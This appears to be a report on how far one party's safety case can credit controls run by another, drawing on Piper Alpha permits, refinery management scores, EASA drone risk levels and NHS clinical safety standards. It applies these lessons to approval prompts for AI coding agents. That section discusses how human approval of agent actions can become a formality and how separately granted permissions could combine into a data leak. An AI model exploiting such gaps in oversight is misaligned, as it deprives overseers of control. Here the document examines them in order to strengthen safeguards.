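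Occidental's written procedure required maintenance staff and operators to inspect the work together and then sign off the permit. But this fell at the end of the shift, when the operators were busy with their own handover, so maintenance staff began signing the permit and leaving it on a desk. Signatures and gas-test results were often missing. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* quotes a 2013 speech in which Cullen said that the permit system was inadequate and had also been "habitually and frequently departed from".

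A platform worker called Rae later told a National Academies workshop that he sometimes went to the control room for a signature, found nobody to help, and had to wait. He also said that Occidental usually shut the platform down for three to six weeks in summer to test the relief valves, but kept producing in 1988 because demand for oil was high. Continuing production made the permits much more important, because operators might need a pump while its relief valve was away for testing.

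Cullen's inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that staff did not follow it, that they had too little training, and that the system was not properly monitored. A lead safety operator checked the permits but reported no problems. Managers never made their own review and took the lack of complaints as a sign that all was well.

They had reasons to check more closely. A rigger's death on the platform in September 1987 had exposed faults in permits and handovers, and a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about permits at company headquarters earlier in 1988. Government inspectors visited in June 1987 and in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Vielvoye (1990) quotes Cullen's verdict that these inspections were "superficial to the point of being little use". Cullen accepted that the inspectors had too few staff and worked from samples, but said they had still missed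 obvious faults.

Maintenance had also undermined the fire protection. The platform's fire pumps could start automatically, but Occidental switched them to manual when divers were in the water, to keep the inlets from drawing them in. Divers worked so often that the pumps were on manual most of the time. An audit in 1983 had recommended ending this practice. Once the fire began, smoke and flames kept everyone away from the pumps. Even if someone had started them, many sprinklers might not have worked, because tests that May had found about half the heads blocked in the module where the fires were most severe. A safety calculation based on the design might have given this system substantial credit, but on the night of the fire its probability of failure was close to 1.

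### Safety cases become law offshore

Before the disaster, offshore safety law consisted largely of detailed rules, which inspectors enforced. Cullen recommended that the company running each installation instead write a safety case and update it regularly and after any significant change. The safety case would have to show that the company's safety management was good enough to keep the platform's design and operation safe.

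The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. The energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen thought the old system had put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety (Hansard, 1990). The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 then required companies in British waters to submit a safety case to HSE for acceptance.

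Under Cullen's scheme, companies would audit themselves, and the regulator would review a selection of those audits and carry out further audits itself where necessary. He also wanted audits to examine what staff did as well as what the procedures required. This may be his most useful recommendation for a developer that wants to credit a deployer's controls.

HSE's offshore division developed an audit along these lines. Blackmore and Shannon (1995), in *Risk-Based Safety Management Auditing*, describe it as free-format and "non-mechanistic". It tests for a clear link between decision-makers and the reality at the worksite. On Piper Alpha, an auditor could have picked one suspended permit and asked the night operators what they knew about it. This kind of audit can expose a broken control, but it does not produce a number for use in a risk calculation.

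### API RP 581's management factor

API RP 581, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute (API), does produce a number. It helps refineries decide which vessels, pipes and tanks to inspect, and when. An API-led group made up mostly of oil refiners began developing it in 1993, according to *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology* (Kaley, 2025).

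Cenosco's *RBI 581 Methodology* (2024), a handbook for software that implements the method, gives the calculation:

probability of failure = generic failure rate × management factor × damage factor

The generic failure rate comes from records across the refining and petrochemical industry. The damage factor reflects the likely corrosion or cracking in a particular piece of equipment, and how well inspectors have measured it. The management factor represents how likely the site is to find damage before it causes a leak. Auditors work it out from a questionnaire worth up to 1,000 points, and convert the result to a percentage:

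management factor = 10^(1 − 0.02 × percentage score)

Suppose a vessel has a generic failure rate of 0.0001 a year and a damage factor of 20. With average management, it would fail 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The score changes that estimate as follows:

| Points | Percentage score | Management factor | Estimated time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 50 years |
| 500 | 50% | 1 | 500 years |
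| 700 | 70% | about 0.4 | about 1,250 years |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.1 | 5,000 years |

Every extra 150 points roughly halves the estimated failure rate.

ReliaSoft's *Defining the Management Score*, a help page for another program, describes 101 questions in 13 categories, covering plant management, operations, maintenance, safety, inspection, training and engineering. Qualified auditors normally do the scoring, but the program also lets the user enter a score from elsewhere or assume 500 without an audit. Badly run sites benefit from assuming 500. A site that would have scored 200 should have a factor of about 4, so assuming 500 makes its equipment look four times as reliable as the method would otherwise estimate.

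The management factor applies equally to every component on the site, so it changes how soon each vessel reaches the company's risk limit but not which vessel has the highest estimated probability of failure. A high score allows longer gaps between inspections, so a site whose score is too generous may take longer to discover the mistake.

The API factor is also narrower in purpose than its name suggests. It concerns damage that builds up over time, such as corrosion, whereas the leak on Piper Alpha came from a plate that a crew had fitted that day. A refinery with excellent corrosion inspectors could still have a poor permit system, so the factor is not a sound estimate of how reliably staff follow permits.

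### One factor for the site or one for each control

HSE became interested in management scores because it advises local planners on building homes near hazardous plants. Its risk calculations used generic failure rates, which reflect average standards, but identical plants can be run very differently. Anderson, in *European State-of-the-Art Research*, cites an estimate that the safety performance of technically similar plants may differ about 1,000-fold, whereas the API factor varies only 100-fold.

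HSE sponsored several attempts to account for this. MANAGER, an early method from the consultancy Technica, used a questionnaire to adjust generic failure rates for the whole site, much as the API method does. HSE also developed STATAS, which Hurst and Ratcliffe based partly on research into how management contributes to accidents (*Development and Application of a Structured Audit Technique*). PRIMA, which followed in the early 1990s, mapped management as a series of loops in which managers set a standard, check the work and correct it. A PRIMA audit produces a description of the weak points in these loops as well as a single factor for the site.

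In *Impact of Process Safety Management Performance and Human Error on Off-Site Risk*, Basri (1997) used PRIMA to audit three chemical sites in Malaysia. The auditors interviewed managers and workers, watched hazardous tasks and checked documents. They rated one site good, one average and one poor, and the best and worst differed by about a factor of 10. At the poor site, adjusting for management doubled the distance at which the risk to an individual fell to one in a million. But Basri found the audit too coarse to predict the reliability of individual tasks, such as connecting the hose that fills a road tanker.

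The European I-Risk project, which began in 1995, therefore adjusted individual inputs to the risk calculation instead of the final failure rate. These included the time between tests of a safety device, how often staff maintained it and how long a repair took. The project divided repair time into 17 components, from the wait before work began to the device's return to service. For each component, auditors assessed influences such as whether staff were available and competent, how managers dealt with pressures that conflicted with safety, and whether the right spare parts arrived.

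This produced more than 8,000 points to assess, far too many for an ordinary audit. Before a trial at a Dutch refinery, the team cut the list to fewer than 500 by grouping points that depended on the same management arrangements. During the three-day audit, which included 19 interviews, the team realised that about 120 would have been enough.

ARAMIS, a European project from the early 2000s, applied a similar idea to individual safety barriers. It starts with the risk reduction a barrier was designed to provide, then lowers that credit if the management behind the barrier is weak. It rates barriers in levels, each representing a tenfold reduction in risk. If poor management lowered a level-two barrier by one level, its credited risk reduction would fall from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. Good management can preserve the designed credit but can't add to it, whereas a high API score can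 make equipment look up to ten times more reliable than average.

Adjusting each control separately can give a very different answer from adjusting the whole site. Suppose a plant relies on alarm response to prevent tank overflows and on permits to stop crews opening live pipes. Each danger arises once a year, and each control should fail one time in ten, which gives 0.2 accidents a year in total. The site scores 700, so an analyst multiplies everything by 0.4 and estimates 0.08 accidents a year. But drills show that operators still miss one alarm in ten, and checks at the worksite show that half of the permits fail to keep the crew away from a live pipe:

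0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 accidents a year

The site score has made the estimate 7.5 times too low, and it gives the company no reason to repair the permit system first.

Adjusting each control separately does not make the controls independent, however. The I-Risk team could shorten its list because the same people and arrangements supported many controls at once. If the plant in this example cut its training budget, alarm response and permits could both get worse in the same month.

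### Do the scores predict accidents?

Researchers tested PRIMA and a questionnaire on safety attitudes by comparing their scores with accident records at six hazardous sites in four European countries. Anderson calls the approach successful and says the regulator and industry strongly supported it, but gives no figures for how well the scores matched the accidents.

Six sites would be weak evidence in any case. If an average plant has one major release a century, six plants would average 0.6 in total over ten years. Researchers would have to count minor accidents instead, and well-run sites may report more of those. Basri's audit also included accident records, so some agreement between its scores and past accidents would be automatic. A fairer test would score the sites first and then count accidents over the following years.

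Basri compared PRIMA with a more detailed model that included the chance of error in individual tasks. He considered the results similar, although at the poor site PRIMA doubled the risk distance while the detailed model increased it by only about 20%. Closer agreement would have been reassuring, but would have shown only that the two models produced the same result.

The estimate can also depend on the assessor. If one assessor gives a refinery 600 points under the API method and another gives it 800, their factors are about 0.63 and 0.25, so the first estimates 2.5 times as many failures as the second. I-Risk tried to limit such differences by giving auditors written descriptions of the best and worst performance on each scale. It also sent two auditors to each interview, but they heard the same answers and could influence each other. To measure disagreement, two teams would have to score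 the same site without discussing it.

A site can also score well for having procedures, whether or not they work. In *Permit to Work Systems*, HSE tells its assessors to look for staff training, regular reviews and a formal handover of equipment after maintenance. Occidental had a written procedure and someone who monitored it, so it could have earned some points on questions about whether these existed. Even a very low mark for permits might have made little difference to the total. If permits accounted for 100 of the 1,000 points, a platform that got none of those and all the rest would score 900, which gives a factor of 0.16, or about six times better than average.

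Adding up points is a poor way to judge controls when the failure of one is enough to cause a disaster. Cullen's four questions suit this better, because a single "no" is a good reason to refuse credit. It is also useful to ask managers, as Macleod and Richardson suggest, when they last audited a critical procedure on the night shift.

Scores also go out of date. Anderson describes how management can "corrode" until an accident is likely, and proposes tracking how often and how well the site still monitors and reviews its own work. If weekly permit checks become monthly and then stop, last year's score no longer describes the site.

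In 2025 Kaley, who has served on an API committee, called for API RP 581 to be retired, though she agreed with a reader that she had chosen her title to grab attention. She credits this kind of risk-based inspection with reducing leaks and saving lives over 30 years, but thinks modern data and AI now make a fully quantitative replacement possible. The original developers thought such a method was beyond the computers of the early 1990s. The fall in leaks is good evidence for inspecting the riskiest equipment first, but weak evidence for the management factor. A new method would have the same problem with management unless companies also collected better evidence of what their staff do.

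### Approval prompts for AI agents

An approval prompt works like a small permit. The insurer's coding agent asks a programmer for approval before it deletes files or uses a new password. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such prompts. In February it had reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

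The 93% figure does not measure how well people catch dangerous requests. A careful programmer would approve most requests if nearly all of them were harmless. Someone who refused 7% at random would have the same approval rate, but would reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.08. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them may have replaced approval with supervision. Supervision helps only if they are watching when something goes wrong and can stop it in time.

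HSE's advice on permits applies well to AI agents. The insurer should limit the number of prompts so that programmers have time to read them. It should also link related requests, because otherwise one manager might let an agent read customer records while another lets it send data to the internet, and neither would know that together they had made a leak possible. When a job is finished, someone should confirm that its temporary permissions have ended. A developer could use a questionnaire to ask who approves permissions, what training they have and who checks their decisions, and refuse credit if the answers reveal a serious gap. But the developer couldn't tell from good answers how often staff stop a dangerous request, and could measure that better by planting test requests. The API formula can't be applied to AI agents yet, because it adjusts an average failure rate from industry records,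 and no comparable average exists for agents. Until one does, a developer can lower the credit for an approval step because of a poor score, but should not raise it because of a good one.

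## Minimum standards for drone operators

A European drone company has to meet a separate minimum standard for each of up to 17 safety objectives. It can't make up for failing one by doing well on the others, whereas a refinery can offset a poor permit system with good marks elsewhere in its management score. For more dangerous flights, the standards are stricter and the company has to provide stronger proof that it meets them.

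The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is the method that sets these standards. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, released version 2.5 in 2024, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it with some amendments in September 2025. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) applies it to the "specific" category of drone flights. These flights are too risky for the "open" category but not risky enough for the "certified" category, which includes flights that carry passengers.

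In these rules, the operator is the organisation that flies the drone. It corresponds to the deployer of an AI system, and the drone's designer corresponds to the developer. The operator writes the safety case, using evidence from the designer where needed, and a national aviation authority decides whether to authorise the flights. When an AI developer credits a deployer's controls, the developer instead writes the safety case using evidence from the deployer, usually with no authority to check either party.

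### From the ground and the air to a risk level

SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with manned aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep clear of each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep them apart. The targets are meant to ensure that drones put bystanders at no greater risk than manned aviation does.

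The operator first works out a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size and top speed and on the most densely populated part of the area where the drone might come down. The operator can then subtract points for measures that reduce the danger, such as flying when fewer people are outside or fitting a parachute. Each point generally represents a tenfold reduction in risk.

The air risk class runs from a to d and reflects how often the drone is likely to meet a manned aircraft. Together, the two classes determine the flight's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL):

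| Air risk class | Ground class 1–2 | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Flights above ground class 7 belong in the certified category.

Each SAIL corresponds to a maximum rate of loss of control. EASA defines loss of control as a situation that no contingency procedure can handle, or whose outcome "highly relies on providence". The limit is one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours at SAIL IV, one in 100,000 at SAIL V and one in a million at SAIL VI. For SAIL III, EASA gives one in 10,000 as a possible rate for losses of control caused by technical faults in the drone. It assumes that such faults cause a tenth of all losses of control, which implies a total limit of one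 in 1,000. If the same tenfold steps apply to the lower levels, SAIL II would allow one in 100 and SAIL I one in ten.

The limits differ because losing control over a town is more likely to kill someone than losing control over a forest. At SAIL IV, the target for deaths on the ground implies that about one loss of control in 100 is fatal:

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 deaths per flight hour

At SAIL V, about one in ten losses of control would be fatal, so the drone can lose control only a tenth as often to meet the same target.

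### Who has to meet each objective

Four of the 17 safety objectives concern only the operator. The operator must have a competent organisation, check that each drone still matches the approved configuration, use outside services that are good enough for the flight, and make sure its crew is fit to fly. Eight others concern only the designer, including those on the drone's reliability and its protection against pilot error.

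The operator shares the other five objectives with other organisations. The designer contributes to maintenance, the radio link and operating procedures, for example by writing the flight manual that the operator's procedures must follow. A training organisation may contribute to crew training and coordination. The operator is responsible for showing the authority that it meets all the objectives, even when another organisation produced the evidence.

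At SAIL I, the operator has to show compliance with eight objectives, only one of which is the designer's responsibility alone. The number of objectives rises to 11 at SAIL II, 16 at SAIL III and 17 from SAIL IV upwards. Low-risk flights therefore rely mostly on the operator, and the designer has to prove more as the risk increases.

EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes who checks this evidence under EU law. National authorities are responsible for checking operations and training, and EASA for checking designs. Up to SAIL III, a national authority may accept the designer's statement that the drone meets the objectives. At SAIL IV the designer needs a verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V and VI it needs a type certificate, the formal approval of an aircraft design.

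Separate rules cover the outside services an operator relies on. Suppose a drone would go out of control if it lost its mobile network connection. At SAIL II, the operator can declare that the network is reliable enough. At SAIL III, the operator needs evidence, such as a service agreement with the network company, and a way to monitor the connection during flight. From SAIL IV, the operator must demonstrate the service's performance, and the authority or a body it designates checks the claim.

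### Integrity and assurance

SORA rates each objective as having low, medium or high robustness. Robustness has two parts. Integrity is how much a control reduces the risk, and assurance is how certain it is that the control achieves this. The general rules for assurance form a ladder of proof:

- Low: the operator declares that it meets the standard. It still needs to have any necessary evidence, which the authority may ask to see later.
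- Medium: the declaration refers to supporting evidence. The operator submits this evidence with its application, unless it has followed a method that EASA has published.
- High: the authority, or a body it designates, verifies the claim before it authorises the flights.

The robustness of a control is the lower of its integrity and its assurance. An excellent maintenance programme has low robustness if the operator's only proof of it is a declaration. Even excellent proof can't raise a mediocre programme's robustness above its integrity.

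A rough calculation shows why this is a sensible rule. Suppose that a maintenance programme misses one dangerous fault in 100 when staff follow it, and every fault when they don't. If there is a one in five chance that an operator that has only made a declaration doesn't follow its programme, the probability of missing a fault is:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208

This is a risk reduction factor of about 5, not 100. Improving the programme so that it misses only one fault in 1,000 would leave the factor at about 5, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt about whether staff follow it. If an audit reduced that doubt to one in 50, the factor for the original programme would rise to about 34.

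The detailed requirements sometimes differ from the general ladder, and take precedence over it. For three objectives that concern the operator, they are roughly as follows:

| Objective | Low robustness | Medium robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent organisation | The operator knows the drone, has checklists and procedures for maintenance and training, and assigns duties. Its operations manual covers all of this. | It also keeps checking that it follows its authorisation, and reports design-related incidents to the designer. The authority or a designated body audits it before the first flight. | It has an adequate management system and holds a light UAS operator certificate, an air operator certificate or an equivalent. |
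| Maintenance | Competent, authorised staff follow written instructions and log their work. | There is also a scheduled maintenance programme that meets an accepted standard. Only staff authorised for that model can release a drone after maintenance. | The operator complies with a separate EU regulation, 2024/1107. |
| Crew training | Training covers the drone, the rules and emergencies. The operator declares this and has evidence available. | The content is the same, but there is an up-to-date syllabus with theoretical and practical training. | The content is the same, but the authority or a designated body validates the syllabus and verifies the crew's competence. |

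Crew training shows the difference between integrity and assurance most clearly, because the required content is the same at all three levels. A pilot at a company with low robustness may be as skilled as one at a company with high robustness, but the authority has less reason to believe it.

Even medium robustness requires an outside audit of the organisation. This is a good check if the auditor watches the crew at work. But EASA allows the audit to be a desk review, which can confirm that checklists exist but not that anyone uses them. The reports to the designer are also valuable because they can show the designer how its drones fail in use.

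An operator can also use flight hours to show that its procedures work. For SAIL III, EASA considers 3,000 flight hours enough testing to support the highest assurance for operating procedures, if the flights meet its conditions and cover the full range of the intended operation. If the drone never went out of control in that time, the operator could claim with about 95% confidence that loss of control happens less than once per 1,000 hours, by the same reasoning as for the 29 planted alerts. The same confidence would take about 30,000 hours at SAIL IV and 300,000 at SAIL V, but EASA accepts this approach only up to SAIL IV.

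### One flight over fields and over a town

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with a drone 2 metres across that has a top speed of 30 metres per second. The drone will fly 100 metres above the ground, out of the pilot's sight and away from airports.

The first route crosses large fields with fewer than five people per square kilometre, which gives a ground risk class of 3. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a presentation on the draft of version 2.5, puts rural flights below 150 metres in air class b. Ground class 3 and air class b give SAIL II.

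The second route crosses a town with up to 3,000 people per square kilometre, so the ground class is 6. The company can lower it to 5 if most people along the route are inside buildings that the drone isn't expected to penetrate. The presentation puts urban flights in air class c, even at low altitude. The result is SAIL IV, which allows at most one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours.

The operator has a part in nine of the 17 objectives, and all nine become stricter over the town:

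| Objective | Fields (SAIL II) | Town (SAIL IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Competent organisation | Low | High |
| Outside services | Low | High |
| Operating procedures | Medium | High |
| Maintenance | Low | Medium |
| Crew training | Low | Medium |
| Crew coordination | Low | Medium |
| Crew fitness | Low | Medium |
| Configuration check | Low | Medium |
| Radio link | Low | Medium |

To fly over the fields, the company can describe its organisation in a manual and declare that its crew has had suitable training. To fly over the town, it needs an operator certificate, a scheduled maintenance programme and a written training syllabus. Both operations require a policy on how crew members declare themselves fit to fly, and for the town the company must also set working hours and rest periods.

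The company has to test its emergency procedures for both routes, either in flight or in a realistic simulation. For the town, the authority or a designated body also has to validate the procedures and the tests. The drone needs a verification report from EASA. Because the crew can't see other aircraft, the company also needs a better way to detect and avoid them.

The result depends heavily on the single point for shelter. Without it, the ground class would stay at 6 and the flight would be at SAIL V. Six of the nine objectives in the table would rise from medium to high, and the drone would need a type certificate. Yet the company can claim this point at low robustness, which usually requires only a declaration. An authority should therefore check the claim against a map of the route and the flight times.

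A second point for shelter would not change the SAIL, because any flight in air class c is at SAIL IV or above. The company would also have to lower the air class, for example by stationing observers along the route who can see the drone, scan the sky and talk to the pilot. With ground class 4 and air class b, the flight would be at SAIL III. The authority would then audit the company instead of requiring a certificate.

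### Objections to the levels

SORA's ground risk classes come from a mathematical model, but its list of safety objectives relies more on judgement. EASA says the list "represents the gained experience of many experts" and calls it a solid starting point. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) lists contributors, including staff from the drone companies Wing, Zipline, Manna and DJI and from aviation regulators. These people know how drones fail, but some of their employers have an interest in keeping the requirements affordable.

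EASA's rules also don't specify how much a validated syllabus or a maintenance log reduces the rate of loss of control. They describe the SAIL as "not quantitative", although each level corresponds to a maximum rate of loss of control. An operator could meet every objective at SAIL IV and still lose control more than once in 10,000 hours, the maximum rate for that level. Authorities could check whether operators stay within the maximum by collecting flight hours and incidents from all operators at the same SAIL. If SAIL IV operators flew a million hours between them, they should lose control no more than about 100 times.

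In 2024, EASA consulted on its design rules for SAIL V and VI and received 106 comments. The rules apply to designers, but some of the objections are relevant to operators too. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01 SAIL V and VI*, several commenters thought that the failure limits, such as one catastrophic failure in 100 million flight hours at SAIL VI, were arbitrary and too strict compared with those for manned aviation. EASA replied that the limits follow from SORA's overall safety targets. This explains where the limits come from, but it doesn't show that a designer or operator who follows the rules will meet them.

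Commenters also described the step from SAIL IV to SAIL V as steep. EASA made no fundamental changes, responding that SAIL V flights are riskier and more complex. That justifies stricter rules, but any method with a few fixed levels will treat some nearly identical flights very differently. For example, flights over a town with 4,900 people per square kilometre and one with 5,100 fall into different ground risk classes, although the danger is almost the same.

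EASA has made one such step less abrupt. Under the previous version of SORA, a drone 3.1 metres across could be in a higher class than a 3-metre one. Version 2.5 lets the operator calculate the area in which a crash could kill someone and choose the class that matches it. EASA's presentation gives the example of a 3.3-metre drone whose calculated area is small enough for the 3-metre class. Calculating the area takes more work than looking up the drone's size, but EASA offers a tool that does it automatically.

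This kind of work is harder for small operators, and the detailed requirements apply in full even to a one-person company. The document that introduced version 2.5 is 204 pages long. In the 2024 consultation, the pilots' association AOPA Sweden complained that the proposed design rules contained so much redundant text that inexperienced readers would struggle to follow them. EASA noted the comment but changed nothing in direct response, though it simplified some of the wording after similar complaints.

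EASA expects audits and the operator's internal organisation to suit the operator's size. It also removed the detailed cybersecurity requirements in the JARUS version because it considered them "insufficiently proportionate". It still stresses the importance of checking for cybersecurity weaknesses, particularly above SAIL III. Removing the requirements spares small companies some paperwork, but an operator could now satisfy all 17 objectives without showing how well it would withstand a cyberattack.

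### What a similar table for AI would need

An AI developer could adopt the rule that a control gets no more credit than its proof supports, and could set a separate minimum for each of a deployer's controls so that good training doesn't make up for unread alerts. But it couldn't yet build a table like SORA's. First, AI deployments have no agreed risk levels. A drone's size, its speed and the number of people below give a reasonable idea of the harm it could do, whereas the harm from an AI agent depends on its permissions, tools and data, which can change within a day. OpenAI's access tiers become stricter as models become more capable, but they don't classify the systems a customer connects to the model. Second, AI has no equivalent of the national aviation authority, which authorises each operator, can demand its evidence and doesn't sell drones. A developer would have to do this through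 contracts with customers it wants to keep. Third, nobody has data on how often an agent goes out of control per 1,000 hours of work, or on how much good staff training reduces that rate. A developer could still use low, medium and high robustness to decide which deployers may run which agents, but it couldn't convert those ratings into risk reduction factors without that data. SORA would also be an incomplete model for AI because it excludes security, and many of the harms that AI developers worry about are deliberate.

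## Two safety cases for health software in England

Most software that English hospitals use in patient care needs two safety cases. The manufacturer writes one about the product, and the hospital writes another about how its staff will use it. When the manufacturer's safety case depends on something the hospital's staff do, the manufacturer transfers that control to the hospital in writing, and the hospital has to take it on. No authority approves each deployment the way an aviation authority approves riskier drone flights.

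### The two standards

The manufacturer follows the DCB0129 standard, and the hospital follows DCB0160. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each side needs a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, to lead the work. Each also keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient, the controls against each one and the risk that remains. A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but every hospital has to write its own for each product, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025).

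According to NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160*, a health organisation that buys software is legally required to ensure that the product and its manufacturer comply with DCB0129. The manufacturer must give the hospital its safety case report, including any controls that the hospital will have to run, which Shahidipour (2026) calls "transferred risk control measures" in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*. DCB0160 makes the hospital responsible for assessing and implementing these controls. Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, which oversees the health service, mentions no duty on the hospital to send its own safety case to the manufacturer.

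Manufacturers can transfer a lot this way. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written under DCB0129, identifies 34 potential hazards and classes nine of them as implementation issues.

Both standards may soon change. NHS England is reviewing them, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. The current versions date from 2018 and apply until NHS England replaces them.

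### One missing allergy

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. A patient mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell. The tool leaves this out of the draft, which the doctor approves. Months later, a colleague who relies on the note prescribes penicillin.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists the omission of critical information as a hazard of these tools. The manufacturer records this in its hazard log and starts with what it can fix itself. In its tests, the tool leaves out one allergy in 50. The manufacturer adds a compulsory allergy field to every note, and the rate falls to one in 500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, it would need about 1,500 test consultations that mention an allergy, with no omissions.

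If patients at this hospital mention an allergy in 10,000 consultations a year, the change has the following effect:

10,000 × 1/50 = 200 omissions a year before the change

10,000 × 1/500 = 20 omissions a year after it

The manufacturer decides that 20 omissions a year is still too many and hands over a further control, in which the doctor checks each draft against what the patient said before approving it. If doctors catch nine omissions in ten, two a year will reach the patients' records.

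| Step | Who is responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Name the control | Manufacturer | Its hazard log and safety case report |
| Accept the control | Hospital, advised by its clinical safety officer | The hospital's own hazard log and safety case |
| Train doctors to do it | Hospital, with any training the manufacturer has agreed to provide | Training records |
| Check each note | The doctor who held the consultation | The approved note |
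| Monitor the checks | Hospital, while the manufacturer tracks the product's performance across customers | Audits and incident reports |

The second step matters most, and a hospital could easily do no more than copy a line from one log to the other. Its safety officer should first find out whether doctors can do the check. If doctors approve the whole morning's notes at lunchtime, they have to remember what a dozen patients said. The hospital could require them to approve each note before they call the next patient. If the clinic is too busy for that, the hospital could reject the control and ask the manufacturer for another, such as an automatic comparison with the allergies already in the patient's record.

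Under NHS England's guidance, users must review and approve the tool's output before anyone acts on it. The hospital has to train them, audit the notes and review incidents. It should also plan retraining for updates, because a new version could omit different things. The guidance warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but does not say how many errors a doctor's review should catch.

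### What the manufacturer can claim

Until the hospital accepts the control, the manufacturer can claim only its own reduction in omissions, from 200 a year to 20. It can add that the number would fall to two at a hospital whose doctors catch nine in ten, but this is a condition of use, and the manufacturer cannot take credit for it.

When someone at the hospital accepts the control, they agree to make sure the checks happen. The manufacturer still doesn't know whether doctors are making them, so it should keep its estimate at 20 until it has results from the hospital.

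Whitton and Mannion (2024), in *How ISO 14971 helps to meet DCB0129 (and vice versa)*, interpret DCB0129 as allowing a manufacturer to rely on controls that other organisations carry out. By contrast, they say ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, leaves the manufacturer responsible for every control. For example, if a device's instructions rely on the customer's backup power, the manufacturer has to verify that this is an effective control.

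Both standards could apply to the note-taking tool. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* says that software that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to count as a medical device, and that the device regulator, the MHRA, has published its own guidance on these products. On Whitton and Mannion's reading, the manufacturer would then need evidence that the doctor's check works. It could give doctors drafts with missing allergies and count how many of the omissions they notice. This would show whether doctors can do the check with this product, but not whether they do it at the end of a long clinic.

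The manufacturer's figure may also be wrong for a particular hospital. NHS England warns that these tools can do worse with some accents and speech disorders. If the tool omits one allergy in 100 among this hospital's patients, there will be 100 omissions a year, not 20, before the doctors' checks. The guidance therefore tells hospitals to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and compare reported performance with what they observe.

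### Do hospitals do their part?

NHS England already asked hospitals for DCB0160 documents in its first guidance on these tools, in April 2025, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Two months later, its national chief clinical information officer warned in a letter that non-compliant tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and that many vendors had not met basic NHS standards, as reported in Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. The officer told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with such suppliers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*.

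NHS England has since set up a national registry of suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse the products. The same guidance tells hospitals not to rely on a supplier's own word about whether its product is a medical device. Treating a place on the registry as proof of safety would be a similar mistake. A hospital also cannot avoid the standards by calling its first deployment a pilot. Pilots may last up to four months, but the supplier still has to comply.

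The best evidence on hospitals covers digital products in general. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations, including hospital trusts, ambulance trusts and the regional boards that plan care. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used by ten organisations counts as ten deployments because each deployment needs its own DCB0160 safety case.

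| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. Each share covers between about 8,500 and 9,300 deployments.

A manufacturer that has written its safety case can get a more relevant figure from the first two rows:

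17.3 ÷ (17.3 + 8.7) ≈ 0.67

Even where the organisation had the manufacturer's safety case on record, it had written its own only about two-thirds of the time. In the other third, it had no safety case of its own in which it could have accepted a transferred control.

The typical organisation had both safety cases for about a quarter of its products. Thirteen organisations had both for every product they used. These organisations used up to 50 products each, so full compliance is possible at a moderate scale. The chair of a national council of clinical safety officers called the findings "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

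The study has several weaknesses. Organisations reported their own figures and disagreed about what counted as health software, so some trusts listed three products and others more than 1,000. The study also left out GP practices and did not separate AI tools from other software. At least two of its four authors also sell clinical safety services, although the numbers come from the NHS bodies.

A missing document does not prove that the software is dangerous. The council of safety officers argued in 2024 that systems which have run for years without trouble probably pose less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for a long time, citing a failure in the national breast screening system that affected 122,000 women and took nine years to discover. Both points are reasonable, but the council's argument doesn't apply to a new AI tool, which has no such record.

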